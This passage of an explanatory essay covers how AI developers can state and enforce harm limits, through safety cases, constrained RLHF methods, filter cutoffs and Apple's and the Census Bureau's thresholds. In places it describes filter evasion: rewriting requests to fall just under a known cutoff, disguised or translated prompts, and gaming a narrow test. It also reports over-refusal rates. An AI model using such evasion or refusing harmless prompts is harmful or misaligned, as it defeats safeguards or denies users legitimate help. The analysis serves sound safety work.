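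Someone who later wants to lower the coefficient to make the chatbot more helpful can see what the higher value was for. Without the limit of 20, the entry would still record what changed, but readers couldn't tell why 10 failures are acceptable and 28 are not. The format also depends on the developers' honesty, since the people who chose the number normally write the report. None of the laws above requires such a report.

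A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system, such as that a chatbot is safe enough to release. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones about the chatbot's abilities and filters, and provides evidence for each. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because it doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In 2025, Google's framework had already called for safety cases before the general release of models that had reached one of its capability thresholds.

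In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short of the required standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

Other industries often set a number that such an argument must meet. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. OpenAI's standard has no comparable figure.

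To see how a safety case could justify a cutoff, suppose a developer claims that its chatbot has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty biological attack. The chatbot receives a billion biology requests a year, 100,000 of them malicious. The table uses the strict and lenient cutoffs from the earlier example, which caught 95% and 80% of malicious requests.

| | Strict cutoff | Lenient cutoff |
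|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests missed per year | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Yearly chance of an attack if one miss in a billion leads to one | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Yearly chance of an attack if one miss in a million leads to one | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |

Both cutoffs meet the limit under the optimistic estimate and miss it by a wide margin under the pessimistic one. The choice of cutoff changes the risk by a factor of four, while the choice of estimate for what a missed request leads to changes it by a factor of a thousand. A developer who had to write this down would learn that testing the filter more precisely can't settle whether the chatbot is safe enough, and would also have to say which estimate it believed and why.

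### Secrecy and private inspection

Developers have two reasons to keep these numbers private. Attackers could use them, and training settings are expensive to discover and useful to competitors. In its 2024 security plans, Anthropic listed training techniques and hyperparameters among the sensitive assets it would restrict employees' access to.

The security argument applies much better to filters than to training. Someone trying to get weapons instructions from a chatbot gains almost nothing from learning that it was trained with a penalty coefficient of 20. Knowing a filter's cutoff is more dangerous if the attacker also has a copy of the classifier, because they could privately rewrite a request until it scored just below the cutoff, without risking an account. Without the classifier, the cutoff is much less useful, because anyone who sends a request already finds out whether it passes.

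The cutoff alone doesn't help the public much either, since a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 could miss 1% of malicious requests or 40%. Error rates and the reasons for accepting them would be more informative.

Some arrangements already exist for checking sensitive details in private. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request a model's documentation and must keep it confidential.

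Companies have also begun to admit outside reviewers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They would have a secure on-site workspace and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic plans to have an outside party review its main risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request such reviews and must approve the reviewers.

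Much of this access depends on the companies' consent, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish harsh findings. Rules for auditors could reduce that problem. OpenAI supports two California bills on the subject, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

Giving auditors access also can't replace stating a limit. If the developer hasn't stated one, an auditor who finds that a filter misses 5% of test attacks has to decide whether that is too many.

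## Can a model be trained to meet a stated harm limit?

Developers can train a model to keep a measured quantity, such as an average harm score, at or below a limit they state in advance. Whether this also keeps actual harm within a limit depends on how well the measurement tracks harm, and the published methods are weakest on this point.

The usual approach is constrained reinforcement learning. It takes harm out of the formula that training maximizes and puts it in a separate condition:

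maximize average reward, subject to average harm ≤ limit

The KL penalty can stay in the formula unchanged. The limit, also called the constraint level, is in the same units as the harm measurement, so a developer who wants at most 1% harmful answers can set it to 1%.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Most methods for solving this problem still subtract a penalty for harm, but they let the weight change during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Training maximizes

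reward − λ × (harm − limit)

and after each round the algorithm updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured harm − limit)

If the result is negative, it sets λ to zero. λ therefore grows while the model exceeds the limit and shrinks once it complies. A fixed penalty coefficient is the special case in which the step size is zero.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives the harmful one 10% of the time. The reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points higher, β is 1, and the limit is 1% harmful answers. With no penalty, training would raise the harmful share to 45%. That is 44 percentage points over the limit, so with a step size of 5, λ rises from 0 to 2.2. If the model then adapts fully to the new penalty weight, the harmful share falls to 8%. The next update raises λ to 2.6, and the share falls to 6%. The steps get smaller as the violation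 shrinks, and λ settles at about 4.4, where 1% of answers are harmful.

Now suppose the developers replace the reward model, and the new one scores the harmful answer 4 points higher instead of 2. With a fixed coefficient of 4.4, the harmful share would rise to about 7%. With a multiplier, λ would rise to 6.4 and the share would return to 1%.

### A problem that no fixed coefficient solves

A fixed coefficient of 4.4 works in the original example, once someone has found it. Ramirez and colleagues give an example where no coefficient works. A single setting x ranges from 0° to 90°. The loss to minimize is cos(x), which could stand for unhelpfulness, and the harm is sin(x). Raising x therefore makes the model both more helpful and more harmful. If harm is limited to 0.5, the best permitted setting is 30°.

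With a fixed coefficient c, training minimizes cos(x) + c × sin(x) instead:

| Setting | Unhelpfulness | Harm | Total at c = 0.9 | Total at c = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

With any coefficient below 1, the total is lowest at 90°, where harm is twice the permitted level. With any coefficient above 1, it is lowest at 0°, where the model does no harm and is as unhelpful as possible. No coefficient makes the total lowest at 30°. Moving from 0° to 30° adds 0.5 of harm and removes only 0.13 of unhelpfulness, while moving from 30° to 90° adds the same amount of harm and removes 0.87. Any coefficient low enough for the first move to reduce the total makes the second move reduce it by more.

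The multiplier method found the right setting at every limit the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only after they damped the changes in λ, which added another number to choose. With the simple update above, λ overshot in both directions, and the setting swung back and forth or got stuck at one end of the range.

The best solution changes if the developers may mix two models. Suppose they send half of all requests to a model at 0° and half to one at 90°. Average harm is 0.5, which meets the limit, and average unhelpfulness is also 0.5, much lower than the 0.87 at 30°. No single reward leads to this mix either. If c is below 1, it is best to send every request to the 90° model, and if c is above 1, to the 0° model. At c = 1 all mixes tie, including using only the harmful 90° model.

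Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, argued in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, that constrained problems are a counterexample to the reward hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of one reward. But the best solution to a constrained problem may require randomizing in exact proportions, and no single reward makes those proportions better than all others.

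This objection is weaker for chatbots trained with a KL penalty. Under that penalty, the best model always gives one specific mix of answers, and raising the coefficient on harm shifts the mix smoothly toward harmless answers. So in theory, some fixed coefficient meets any achievable limit on average harm, as 4.4 did. Real training only approximates the theory, but the main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the right coefficient beforehand.

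### How hard the right coefficient is to find

Ramirez and colleagues tested this with a small classifier that sorts 400 points into two equal classes. They required it to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%, which forces it to make some mistakes. They then tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed coefficients and as step sizes for a multiplier.

None of the 20 coefficients brought the average probability to the target. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The closest coefficient, 2.15, met the requirement and exceeded the target by 5 percentage points, but the classifier's accuracy was only 74%, compared with 84% for all 15 step sizes that hit the target.

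In the successful runs, the multiplier ended between 1.83 and 1.86, but the grid of fixed coefficients had no value between 1 and 2.15. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that works. The experiment therefore shows that a multiplier is much easier to tune, but leaves open whether a fixed coefficient could also have worked.

In another experiment, the researchers wanted a network to use at most half of its connections, to within one percentage point. They needed seven full training runs to find a coefficient that met this target. A multiplier can reach such a target in one run. Updating the multiplier added about 2% to the training time in this experiment and 5% in the classification task.

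When a large model is trained with a multiplier, λ responds partly to noise because harm is estimated from small batches of answers. The model may also meet the limit on its training prompts but exceed it on new ones, though the same is true with a penalty. If no model can meet the limit, λ keeps growing, which at least shows developers that the limit is too strict.

### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues applied this method to chatbots in 2023. They started with a version of Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that gave harmful answers about as often as harmless ones. They trained it in three rounds. In each, crowdworkers judged new answers, and the researchers trained a reward model and a cost model on those judgments, then used reinforcement learning to maximize the reward under a limit on cost. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also attacked their latest model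 and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness in human comparisons, which corresponds to beating the original model about 89% of the time.

To test the multiplier, the researchers trained other models with fixed coefficients of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest made the models more helpful but less safe, and the three highest made them safer but less helpful. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but these improved on the original model less than the one trained with the multiplier did.

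That comparison favors the multiplier, but as in the classification experiment, the best coefficient might lie between two of the values tested. The researchers also tuned the multiplier, changing its starting value from 1 to 0.5 and back, and quadrupling its step size after the first round. For every method they compared, they chose among versions saved at different points in training, partly by having people judge a small sample of answers. This shouldn't bias the comparison, but the final model is partly a result of that selection as well as of the limit.

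The drop to 2.45% reflects the whole project, including three rounds of new data and retrained cost models. The paper has no matching three-round project with a fixed coefficient, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the multiplier.

### How "no harmful answer" became an average

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less, where a cost above zero marks an answer as harmful. Guaranteeing this for every possible answer is difficult with reinforcement learning, so they instead required the average cost to stay below a limit of −d, where the number d controls how likely harmful answers are.

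The table of training settings in the appendix lists this limit as 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. The paper doesn't explain the change. Perhaps the first model met the limit of 0 but still gave too many harmful answers, which is possible because the limit applies to the average cost. In the table below, answers with a cost above zero count as harmful.

| 100 answers | Average cost | Harmful answers | Meets a limit of 0? | Meets a limit of −3? |
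|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 at −2, 10 at +15 | −0.3 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 90 at −5, 10 at +15 | −3.0 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 at −2 | −2.0 | 0 | Yes | No |

The model in the second row meets the stricter limit even though a tenth of its answers are harmful, because its harmless answers score as very safe. The model in the third row never gives a harmful answer but fails to meet it. A limit of −3 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular share of harmful answers. The limit may also have meant different things in the two rounds, since the researchers trained a new cost model for each.

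Whether a model meets the limit also depends on the mix of training prompts, some of which had nothing to do with safety. Adding more questions about cooking would lower the average harm score and could bring a model under the limit without changing any of its dangerous answers.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by instead limiting the share of harmful answers, meaning those with a cost above zero. This measure would rank all three models in the table correctly, but it treats a mild insult and a recipe for poison as equally bad. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst tenth of answers, which is +15 in the first two rows and −2 in the third. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and others developed constrained methods for this kind of tail risk in a 2017 paper, which Dai and colleagues cite as the source of their own formulation. A limit on the worst tenth still permits a terrible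 answer once in a million, so for weapons instructions the developer would have to limit a much smaller fraction of the worst answers, where there are few examples to measure.

### Testing before returning a model

Even a limit on the average may hold only on the prompts used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a test on prompts held back from training, with a stated probability of error. Its method, HC-RLHF, follows a framework for "Seldonian algorithms" that Philip Thomas and others published in 2019. The user of such an algorithm defines unacceptable behavior and limits the probability that the algorithm will return a solution that shows it. If the algorithm can't establish with enough confidence that a solution is acceptable, it returns "No Solution Found".

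HC-RLHF sets some prompts aside, trains a model on the rest with a Lagrange multiplier, and measures the cost of the model's answers to the reserved prompts. It then calculates a cautious estimate of the true average:

measured average + t × (standard deviation/√number of answers)

The standard deviation measures how much the costs vary, and t depends on the permitted error. With a permitted error of 10% and a large sample, t is about 1.28. The algorithm returns the model only if the cautious estimate is within the limit.

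If a test sample from the model with 90% of its answers at −2 and 10% at +15 has exactly those proportions, the average is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 5.1. With 400 test answers, the cautious estimate is +0.03, so the model fails a limit of 0. With 4,000 answers, the estimate is −0.2, so the model passes. The larger test gives more certainty about the average, but the model still gives a harmful answer one time in ten.

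HC-RLHF also trains against a stricter condition than the one it tests, to make passing more likely. It adds a safety margin to the average cost. Two numbers set the size of this margin, and the researchers chose them by seeing which values balanced safety and helpfulness well. These tuning parameters are fairly harmless, because a bad choice can lead to an unhelpful model or to no model at all, but it doesn't change what counts as passing.

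The researchers tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with a permitted error of 10%, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. Every model passed its test, so the experiment included no case of the algorithm declining to return one.

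HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were each tested on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at five harm limits, from 0 down to −12, with one training run at each limit. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. It also preferred HC-RLHF on helpfulness.

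The guarantee depends on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. Chittepu and colleagues warn that it may weaken when users rephrase requests to avoid detection or when rare harmful requests become common. Both are likely for a public chatbot. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works will use it again, even if it was rare in the test.

### Giving unsafe answers zero probability

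Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the original requirement that no answer may be harmful. They note that under a KL penalty, the best model meeting this requirement is the one ordinary training would produce, with every unsafe answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 100%.

To approximate that model, they change the data instead of adding a penalty. SafeDPO applies direct preference optimization to pairs ranked by helpfulness, and adds a label for whether each answer is safe:

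- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them, so training favors the safe one.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

The method uses no reward model, cost model or multiplier. It has one extra setting, which widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers. The researchers prove that this setting doesn't change the best possible model, but a very high value made the trained model less helpful.

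The proof behind SafeDPO contains a formula for how large a fixed penalty has to be to keep the unsafe share of answers to any prompt below a chosen level ε:

penalty ≥ (highest reward − lowest reward) + β × ln((1 − s)/s) + β × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

Here s is the smallest share of safe answers that the reference model gives to any prompt. In the earlier example with two answers, the rewards differ by 2 points, s is 90%, β is 1 and ε is 1%. The formula then gives 4.4, the value at which the multiplier settled, so a developer could calculate a coefficient from a stated limit. But the formula is based on the worst case. If rewards across all answers ranged over 20 points, it would give a penalty of 22.4, which would make the harmful answer in that example practically impossible instead of holding it at 1%. The formula also assumes that training can identify every unsafe answer.

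Trained models do not reach the ideal of no unsafe answers. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters trained with SafeDPO, a cost model classified between 95.5% and 97.9% of answers as harmless. GPT-4 rated all of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers harmless. People who judged answers to 100 questions gave SafeDPO a safety score of 94.3%, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF, and found the two methods about equally helpful.

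The stricter aim had a cost on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones.

| | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 31 of 250 (12.4%) |
| Unsafe prompts that drew a harmful answer | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 0 of 200 |

SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts and gave 31 fewer harmful answers. A developer who asks for no harmful answers should expect this kind of tradeoff, because a model that can't distinguish borderline questions from dangerous ones can reliably avoid harmful answers only by refusing both.

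Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, simplify training while keeping a limit on average harm. They combine a Lagrange multiplier with direct preference optimization, which requires training two models instead of Safe RLHF's three. They report a better balance of helpfulness and safety than SafeDPO achieves on the same kind of data. They also point out that an earlier simplified method works only if the user already knows the right value of the multiplier, which is the same difficulty as choosing a fixed coefficient.

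### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier and go back to a fixed weight, but apply it only to harm above the limit:

average reward − weight × max(0, average cost − limit)

This penalty stops rewarding reductions in harm once the model has met its target, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps rewarding them. It also solves the example with cosine and sine. With a limit of 0.5, the total is 0.5 times the weight at 90° and 0.87 at 30°, where there is no penalty. The best setting is therefore 30° for any weight above 1.73, however large. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism because the limit remains part of the optimization problem.

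Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps any violation as small as the developer likes. If average rewards run from 0 to 10 and the average cost may exceed the limit by at most 0.01, a weight of 1,000 is enough. In practice they used a more moderate weight, which they chose by trying several and comparing how each balanced helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 30, all answers fell in the safe region, but many useful ones scored poorly on helpfulness. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) were still unsafe.

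The word "certifiable" applies more to the idealized problem with a very large weight than to the models the researchers trained. The limit also applies only to average cost. The researchers considered a limit on every answer but rejected it because the worst violation would dominate training.

### The cost model behind the limit

Pandit and colleagues also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier they trained on 2,500 examples labeled safe or unsafe. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained four chatbots and had people judge the answers to a sample of the researchers' own test prompts.

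| Cost model | Training method | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | Fixed penalty above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed penalty above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the training method raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points, changing only the cost model raised it by 11, and changing both raised it by almost 30. The test prompts came from the same collection as the new classifier's training data, which probably helped the classifier. Still, the results suggest that a developer may gain more from a better measure of harm than from a better way of enforcing the limit.

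Researchers disagree about how accurate Safe RLHF's cost model was. Dai and colleagues reported that theirs correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe, depending on the round. When Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers, it caught all 534 unsafe ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 58%. Both results seem unlikely to be right for the same model, so the two teams may have used different versions or settings.

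Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the way the cost model learns. It trains on comparisons as well as labels, and a comparison between two safe answers pushes up the less safe one's cost, possibly above zero, where it counts as unsafe. In their example with five answers to a prompt, ten comparisons outweigh five labels, and a safe answer ends up with a cost of +0.1. But in the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison also includes the labels of both answers. With that weighting, the same answer ends up below zero, at −0.45, so the example doesn't explain the false alarms.

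If the cost model does flag most safe answers, an average limit of 0 is stricter than it looks, and training will push a chatbot toward whatever wording the cost model accepts. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the limit doesn't cover it.

A more basic problem with HC-RLHF is that its cost limit of 0 has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without labels for safe and unsafe. As with a reward model, comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so adding 5 points to every answer's cost would leave the predictions unchanged but turn an average of −0.3 into +4.7. Dai and colleagues had earlier tried such a cost model on their own data. It identified safe and unsafe answers correctly only 55% of the time, and they found no usable threshold between the two groups. HC-RLHF's statistical guarantee can therefore be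 sound even though nobody has established that the scores it covers are connected to harm.

| Method | What the limit applies to | How training enforces it | Model size | What decides whether an answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Multiplier | 7 billion | Cost model trained on comparisons and labels |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a stated chance of error | Multiplier, then a test on new prompts | 1.5 to 3 billion | Cost model trained on comparisons only |
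| SafeDPO | Every answer | Reordered training pairs | 1.5 to 13 billion | Safety labels in the training data |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average cost | Fixed penalty above the limit | 7 billion | Classifier trained on labels |

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and three of the four methods used training data largely from Dai and colleagues' group. The results may not hold for much larger models or for harms that ordinary crowdworkers can't recognize, such as a subtle improvement to a weapon.

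A developer can use the learned score in training but not in the final test. HC-RLHF's procedure would work just as well with human judgments. For the 1% limit on usable weapons instructions, training could use a classifier's scores to lower the rate, and human raters would then judge the model's answers to 2,000 new prompts. The model would pass with 12 or fewer failures. If the test included a kind of instruction that the classifier had overlooked, the raters might catch it.

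That test also needs new prompts after each failure, because a team that reused the same 2,000 would gradually fit the model to them. Even with new prompts, a model whose true rate is just over 1% has nearly a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the team kept making small changes and ran ten independent tests, such a model would have about a 32% chance of passing at least once. People can write only a limited number of good attack prompts, so a developer who promises a low error rate also has to decide how many attempts to allow.

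## Should safety requirements be kept separate from tuning parameters?

A developer can have a safety requirement without using a constrained training method, as long as it tests each finished model against a written limit. The main reason to write the limit down is accountability.

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. Suppose it screens loan applications, and the gap between the groups' error rates should be zero. If the team lowers the coefficient on that gap, accuracy improves and a small gap appears. The team reports only the accuracy. Anyone with access to the classifier could still measure the gap, but no document states an acceptable level. If the specification had set a limit of zero, someone would have had to raise it to 2, and a reader could ask why.

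Unlike a coefficient, a limit also keeps its meaning when the developer replaces the reward model, so someone comparing a company's models over several years could learn more from the limits than the coefficients.

Ramirez and colleagues make this argument only for non-negotiable requirements. They advise developers to decide first whether something is a requirement or a preference, and to keep using penalties for preferences.

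### Four objections

Many harms are matters of degree. A model that fails on 21 of 2,000 test prompts is hardly worse than one that fails on 20, but only the second meets a 1% limit. The limit also gives the developer no reason to reduce failures below 1%. Suppose one model fails on 0.9% of prompts and another on 0.1%, and the first is slightly more helpful. A developer who considers only the limit and helpfulness would choose the first, though most people would give up a little helpfulness to cut weapons instructions by a factor of nine.

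The objection is a good argument for keeping the coefficient, but it doesn't count against adding a limit, because a developer can use both. The limit sets a ceiling, and a penalty still rewards reductions below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats industrial risk in a similar way. Below its yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and down to about one in a million, it expects companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

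Another problem is that many measures are proxies, and no particular level of them means much. A limit of 10 nats on KL divergence is no easier to relate to harm than a KL weight of 0.01. The same is true of the limit on average cost in Safe RLHF, which moved from 0 to −3 between training rounds. Ramirez and colleagues concede this point and list proxies without a clear threshold among the cases where a penalty may be better.

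For weapons instructions, the developer can leave the proxy to training and set the limit on something people can count. This is much harder for sycophancy or emotional dependence on a chatbot, because there is no agreed way to count either. A developer could require each version to be no worse than the last, which needs no absolute scale. But if each release is allowed to be even 5% worse than the one before, the tenth could be 63% worse than the original. The objection therefore still applies to harms that people can compare but not yet count.

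A published limit also gives a company a reason to look good on one test. Suppose a chatbot gives usable weapons instructions in response to 3% of attack prompts in every language. Its developer trains it on English prompts until the English rate falls to 0.5%, but the rate in other languages stays at 3%. The chatbot now passes a 1% limit that applies to English, but an attacker can still get the 3% rate by translating prompts into another language.

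Secret prompts, outside testers and new kinds of attack all make a test harder to game, but they cost money, and changing the test makes results less comparable from year to year. Leaving out the limit wouldn't stop the gaming, because a company could still run ten tests and publish the three with the best results. The risk of gaming is a reason to test broadly and to distrust a narrow limit.

The last objection is that a developer can tune the limit too. Anyone who can change a coefficient from 20 to 10 in a settings file can just as easily change a limit from 1% to 2%. A team could also train the model first, find that it fails on 0.8% of prompts, and then announce a limit of 1%.

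This objection is strongest against the version of the accountability argument made by Ramirez and colleagues, who write that fixed penalties weaken accountability "by construction". The form of the optimization problem doesn't settle the matter by itself. Only people with access to a limit can see that it has been relaxed, and inside a company those may be the same engineers who wanted to relax it. A limit adds accountability if the developer sets it before seeing the results, and if the people who tune the model can't change it without telling someone who might object. Disclosure laws could help with the second condition, but existing laws mostly don't cover such limits.

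### Apple's match threshold

A developer can avoid some of these problems by calculating a parameter from a requirement. Apple did this in August 2021, when it planned to scan photos that users upload to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. The system would have reduced each photo to a short code, called a hash, and compared that hash with those of known images. Once an account had enough matches, Apple's staff would have reviewed the matching photos and reported confirmed cases.

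Apple (2021) published the requirement behind its match threshold, a tuning parameter. The chance of wrongly flagging any given account had to be below one in a trillion. With a billion accounts, the expected number of false flags would be less than 0.001.

To find the threshold, Apple first compared 100 million ordinary photos with the database and got three false matches. It then assumed a higher rate of one in a million. (Apple described this margin as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 33.) It also assumed that every user had more photos than the largest real library contained. From these assumptions, Apple arrived at a threshold of 30 matches.

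Apple didn't publish the library size, but a reader can estimate it. If false matches are independent and occur once per million photos, a threshold of 15 matches meets the requirement for a library of a million photos, and a threshold of 30 meets it for about 6 million. At the error rate Apple measured, a library of a million photos would need a threshold of only six.

Apple reserved the right to change the threshold as it learned more about the real error rate, but promised never to set it below the level that the one-in-a-trillion limit required. Apple could therefore tune the parameter while the requirement stayed the same. It would also publish the threshold for each version of its operating systems, and users could look it up on their own devices, so outsiders could see any change.

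Outsiders could not verify the error rate. In Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions*, the privacy researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis pointed out that nobody outside Apple knew what the test photos showed. Lewis also considered 100 million photos a small sample, since WhatsApp users alone were sharing 4.5 billion a day in 2017. The sample size seems to matter less than what the photos showed and whether errors are independent. Three errors in 100 million make a true rate above 9 in 100 million very unlikely for photos of that kind, and Apple assumed a higher rate of 100 in 100 million. But thirty nearly identical pictures from one burst could all match for the same reason.

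Attackers could also produce false matches on purpose. Later that August, programmers extracted a version of the hashing software from Apple's operating system and created different images that had the same hash. Apple had planned a second check on its servers for such cases, followed by the human review.

The requirement protected innocent users, as did the limits Anthropic set for its first constitutional classifiers. Apple set no limit on how many collections of abuse images the system could miss, and someone with 29 matching images would have stayed below the threshold.

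Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had been dropped. In a statement quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), Apple said it had concluded that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. Scanning could create new openings for attackers, and governments might demand searches for other kinds of content. The one-in-a-trillion limit addressed neither worry. Lewis had written that better evidence on error rates would have answered many of the technical objections but none of the moral ones. A requirement can be exact and well supported without covering the harm people care about most.

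### Picking a cutoff to meet an error rate

Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others introduced conformal risk control in a 2022 paper. It works directly from labeled examples, whereas Apple's calculation needed an assumed error rate. The developer states an acceptable average loss α, and the method computes a cutoff that meets it.

For a safety filter, the loss could be 1 if a harmful request passes and 0 if the filter blocks it. The developer collects n harmful requests and counts the misses at each possible cutoff. It then chooses the highest cutoff for which

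(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 counts the next request as a miss, which is the worst case. The method also works for graded losses, such as a severity score, if they have a known maximum and never rise when the filter gets stricter.

With α at 5% and 999 harmful examples, the filter may miss at most 49. With 99 examples, it may miss four, and with 19, none. With fewer than 19, no cutoff qualifies, and the filter has to block everything. A limit of one miss in a million would require at least 999,999 labeled harmful requests, so the method is of little use for very rare failures.

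The next harmful request has at most a 5% chance of passing, but only on average over all the sets of examples the developer might have collected. The cutoff chosen from one particular set can let more through: with 99 examples and four permitted misses, there is about a 44% chance that the filter's true miss rate is above 5%. A developer who wants confidence in the specific filter it releases needs a stricter test, like the one in HC-RLHF, which caps the probability of approving a model that exceeds the limit.

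Both approaches assume that future requests resemble the examples. Conformal risk control specifically assumes exchangeability, which means that the new request was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. Suppose 95% of the harmful examples are plainly worded and the filter misses 2% of those, while the other 5% use a disguise that the filter misses 60% of the time. The filter's overall miss rate is 4.9%, which is within the limit. If attackers learn about the disguise and use it for half of their requests, the miss rate rises to 31%, even though the filter and cutoff haven't changed.

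Extensions of the method can correct for a change in the mix if the developer knows the change in advance. Attackers don't disclose their changes, so a developer would have to keep collecting new examples and recalculating the cutoff. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to attacks the developer had already found.

Conformal risk control separates the two decisions cleanly. Someone chooses α, and the cutoff follows from α and the data. An engineer who wants a more lenient filter has to get a higher α approved, find a better classifier, or change the examples, which is the option that needs the most scrutiny.

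### A parameter with an exact meaning

The differential privacy parameter ε is a good test case because, unlike a penalty coefficient, it already has a precise meaning. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others defined in 2006, is a way of publishing statistics about people with random noise added. In its basic form, it requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε.

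In differential privacy, the parameter ε limits what a reader can learn about anyone from published statistics. Suppose a neighbor thinks there is a 0.1% chance that your census form contains some unusual answer. The published statistics can multiply those odds by at most e^ε.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | Highest possible suspicion, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
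| 4.5 | 90 | 8% |
| 12.2 | about 200,000 | 99.5% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | 99.9997% |

The last three values come from the 2020 US Census. The Census Bureau released demonstration data at 4.5 and, in April 2021, at 12.2. In June 2021, a committee of senior officials set ε at 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, of which 17.14 went to data about people and 2.47 to data about housing. (The bureau used a variant of differential privacy that also allows a tiny probability of exceeding the bound.)

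The bureau chose these values largely by setting a numerical target for accuracy and accepting whatever level of privacy resulted. For the April data, it wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group to be within 5 percentage points of the original count at least 95% of the time, in any area with at least 500 people. When data users asked for more accuracy, the bureau raised ε again.

Some demographers argued that the noise would make data on small places and minorities unreliable, while some privacy researchers thought an ε of 19.61 was too high to guarantee much privacy. Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the bureau from using the method, and a federal court declined to block it that June. John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, had argued in a 2019 paper with Ian Schmutte that the balance between privacy and accuracy is a choice for society. People have to decide how much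 accuracy a given amount of privacy is worth, because the mathematics only shows what each value of ε guarantees.

A parameter with an exact meaning may still not provide a useful guarantee. At 19.61, the worst-case bound allows an attacker to become nearly certain of a person's answer. The real protection was probably much better, since the worst case assumes the attacker can exploit all of the published data about one person. Finding out how much better requires simulating attacks, much as developers do with chatbots.

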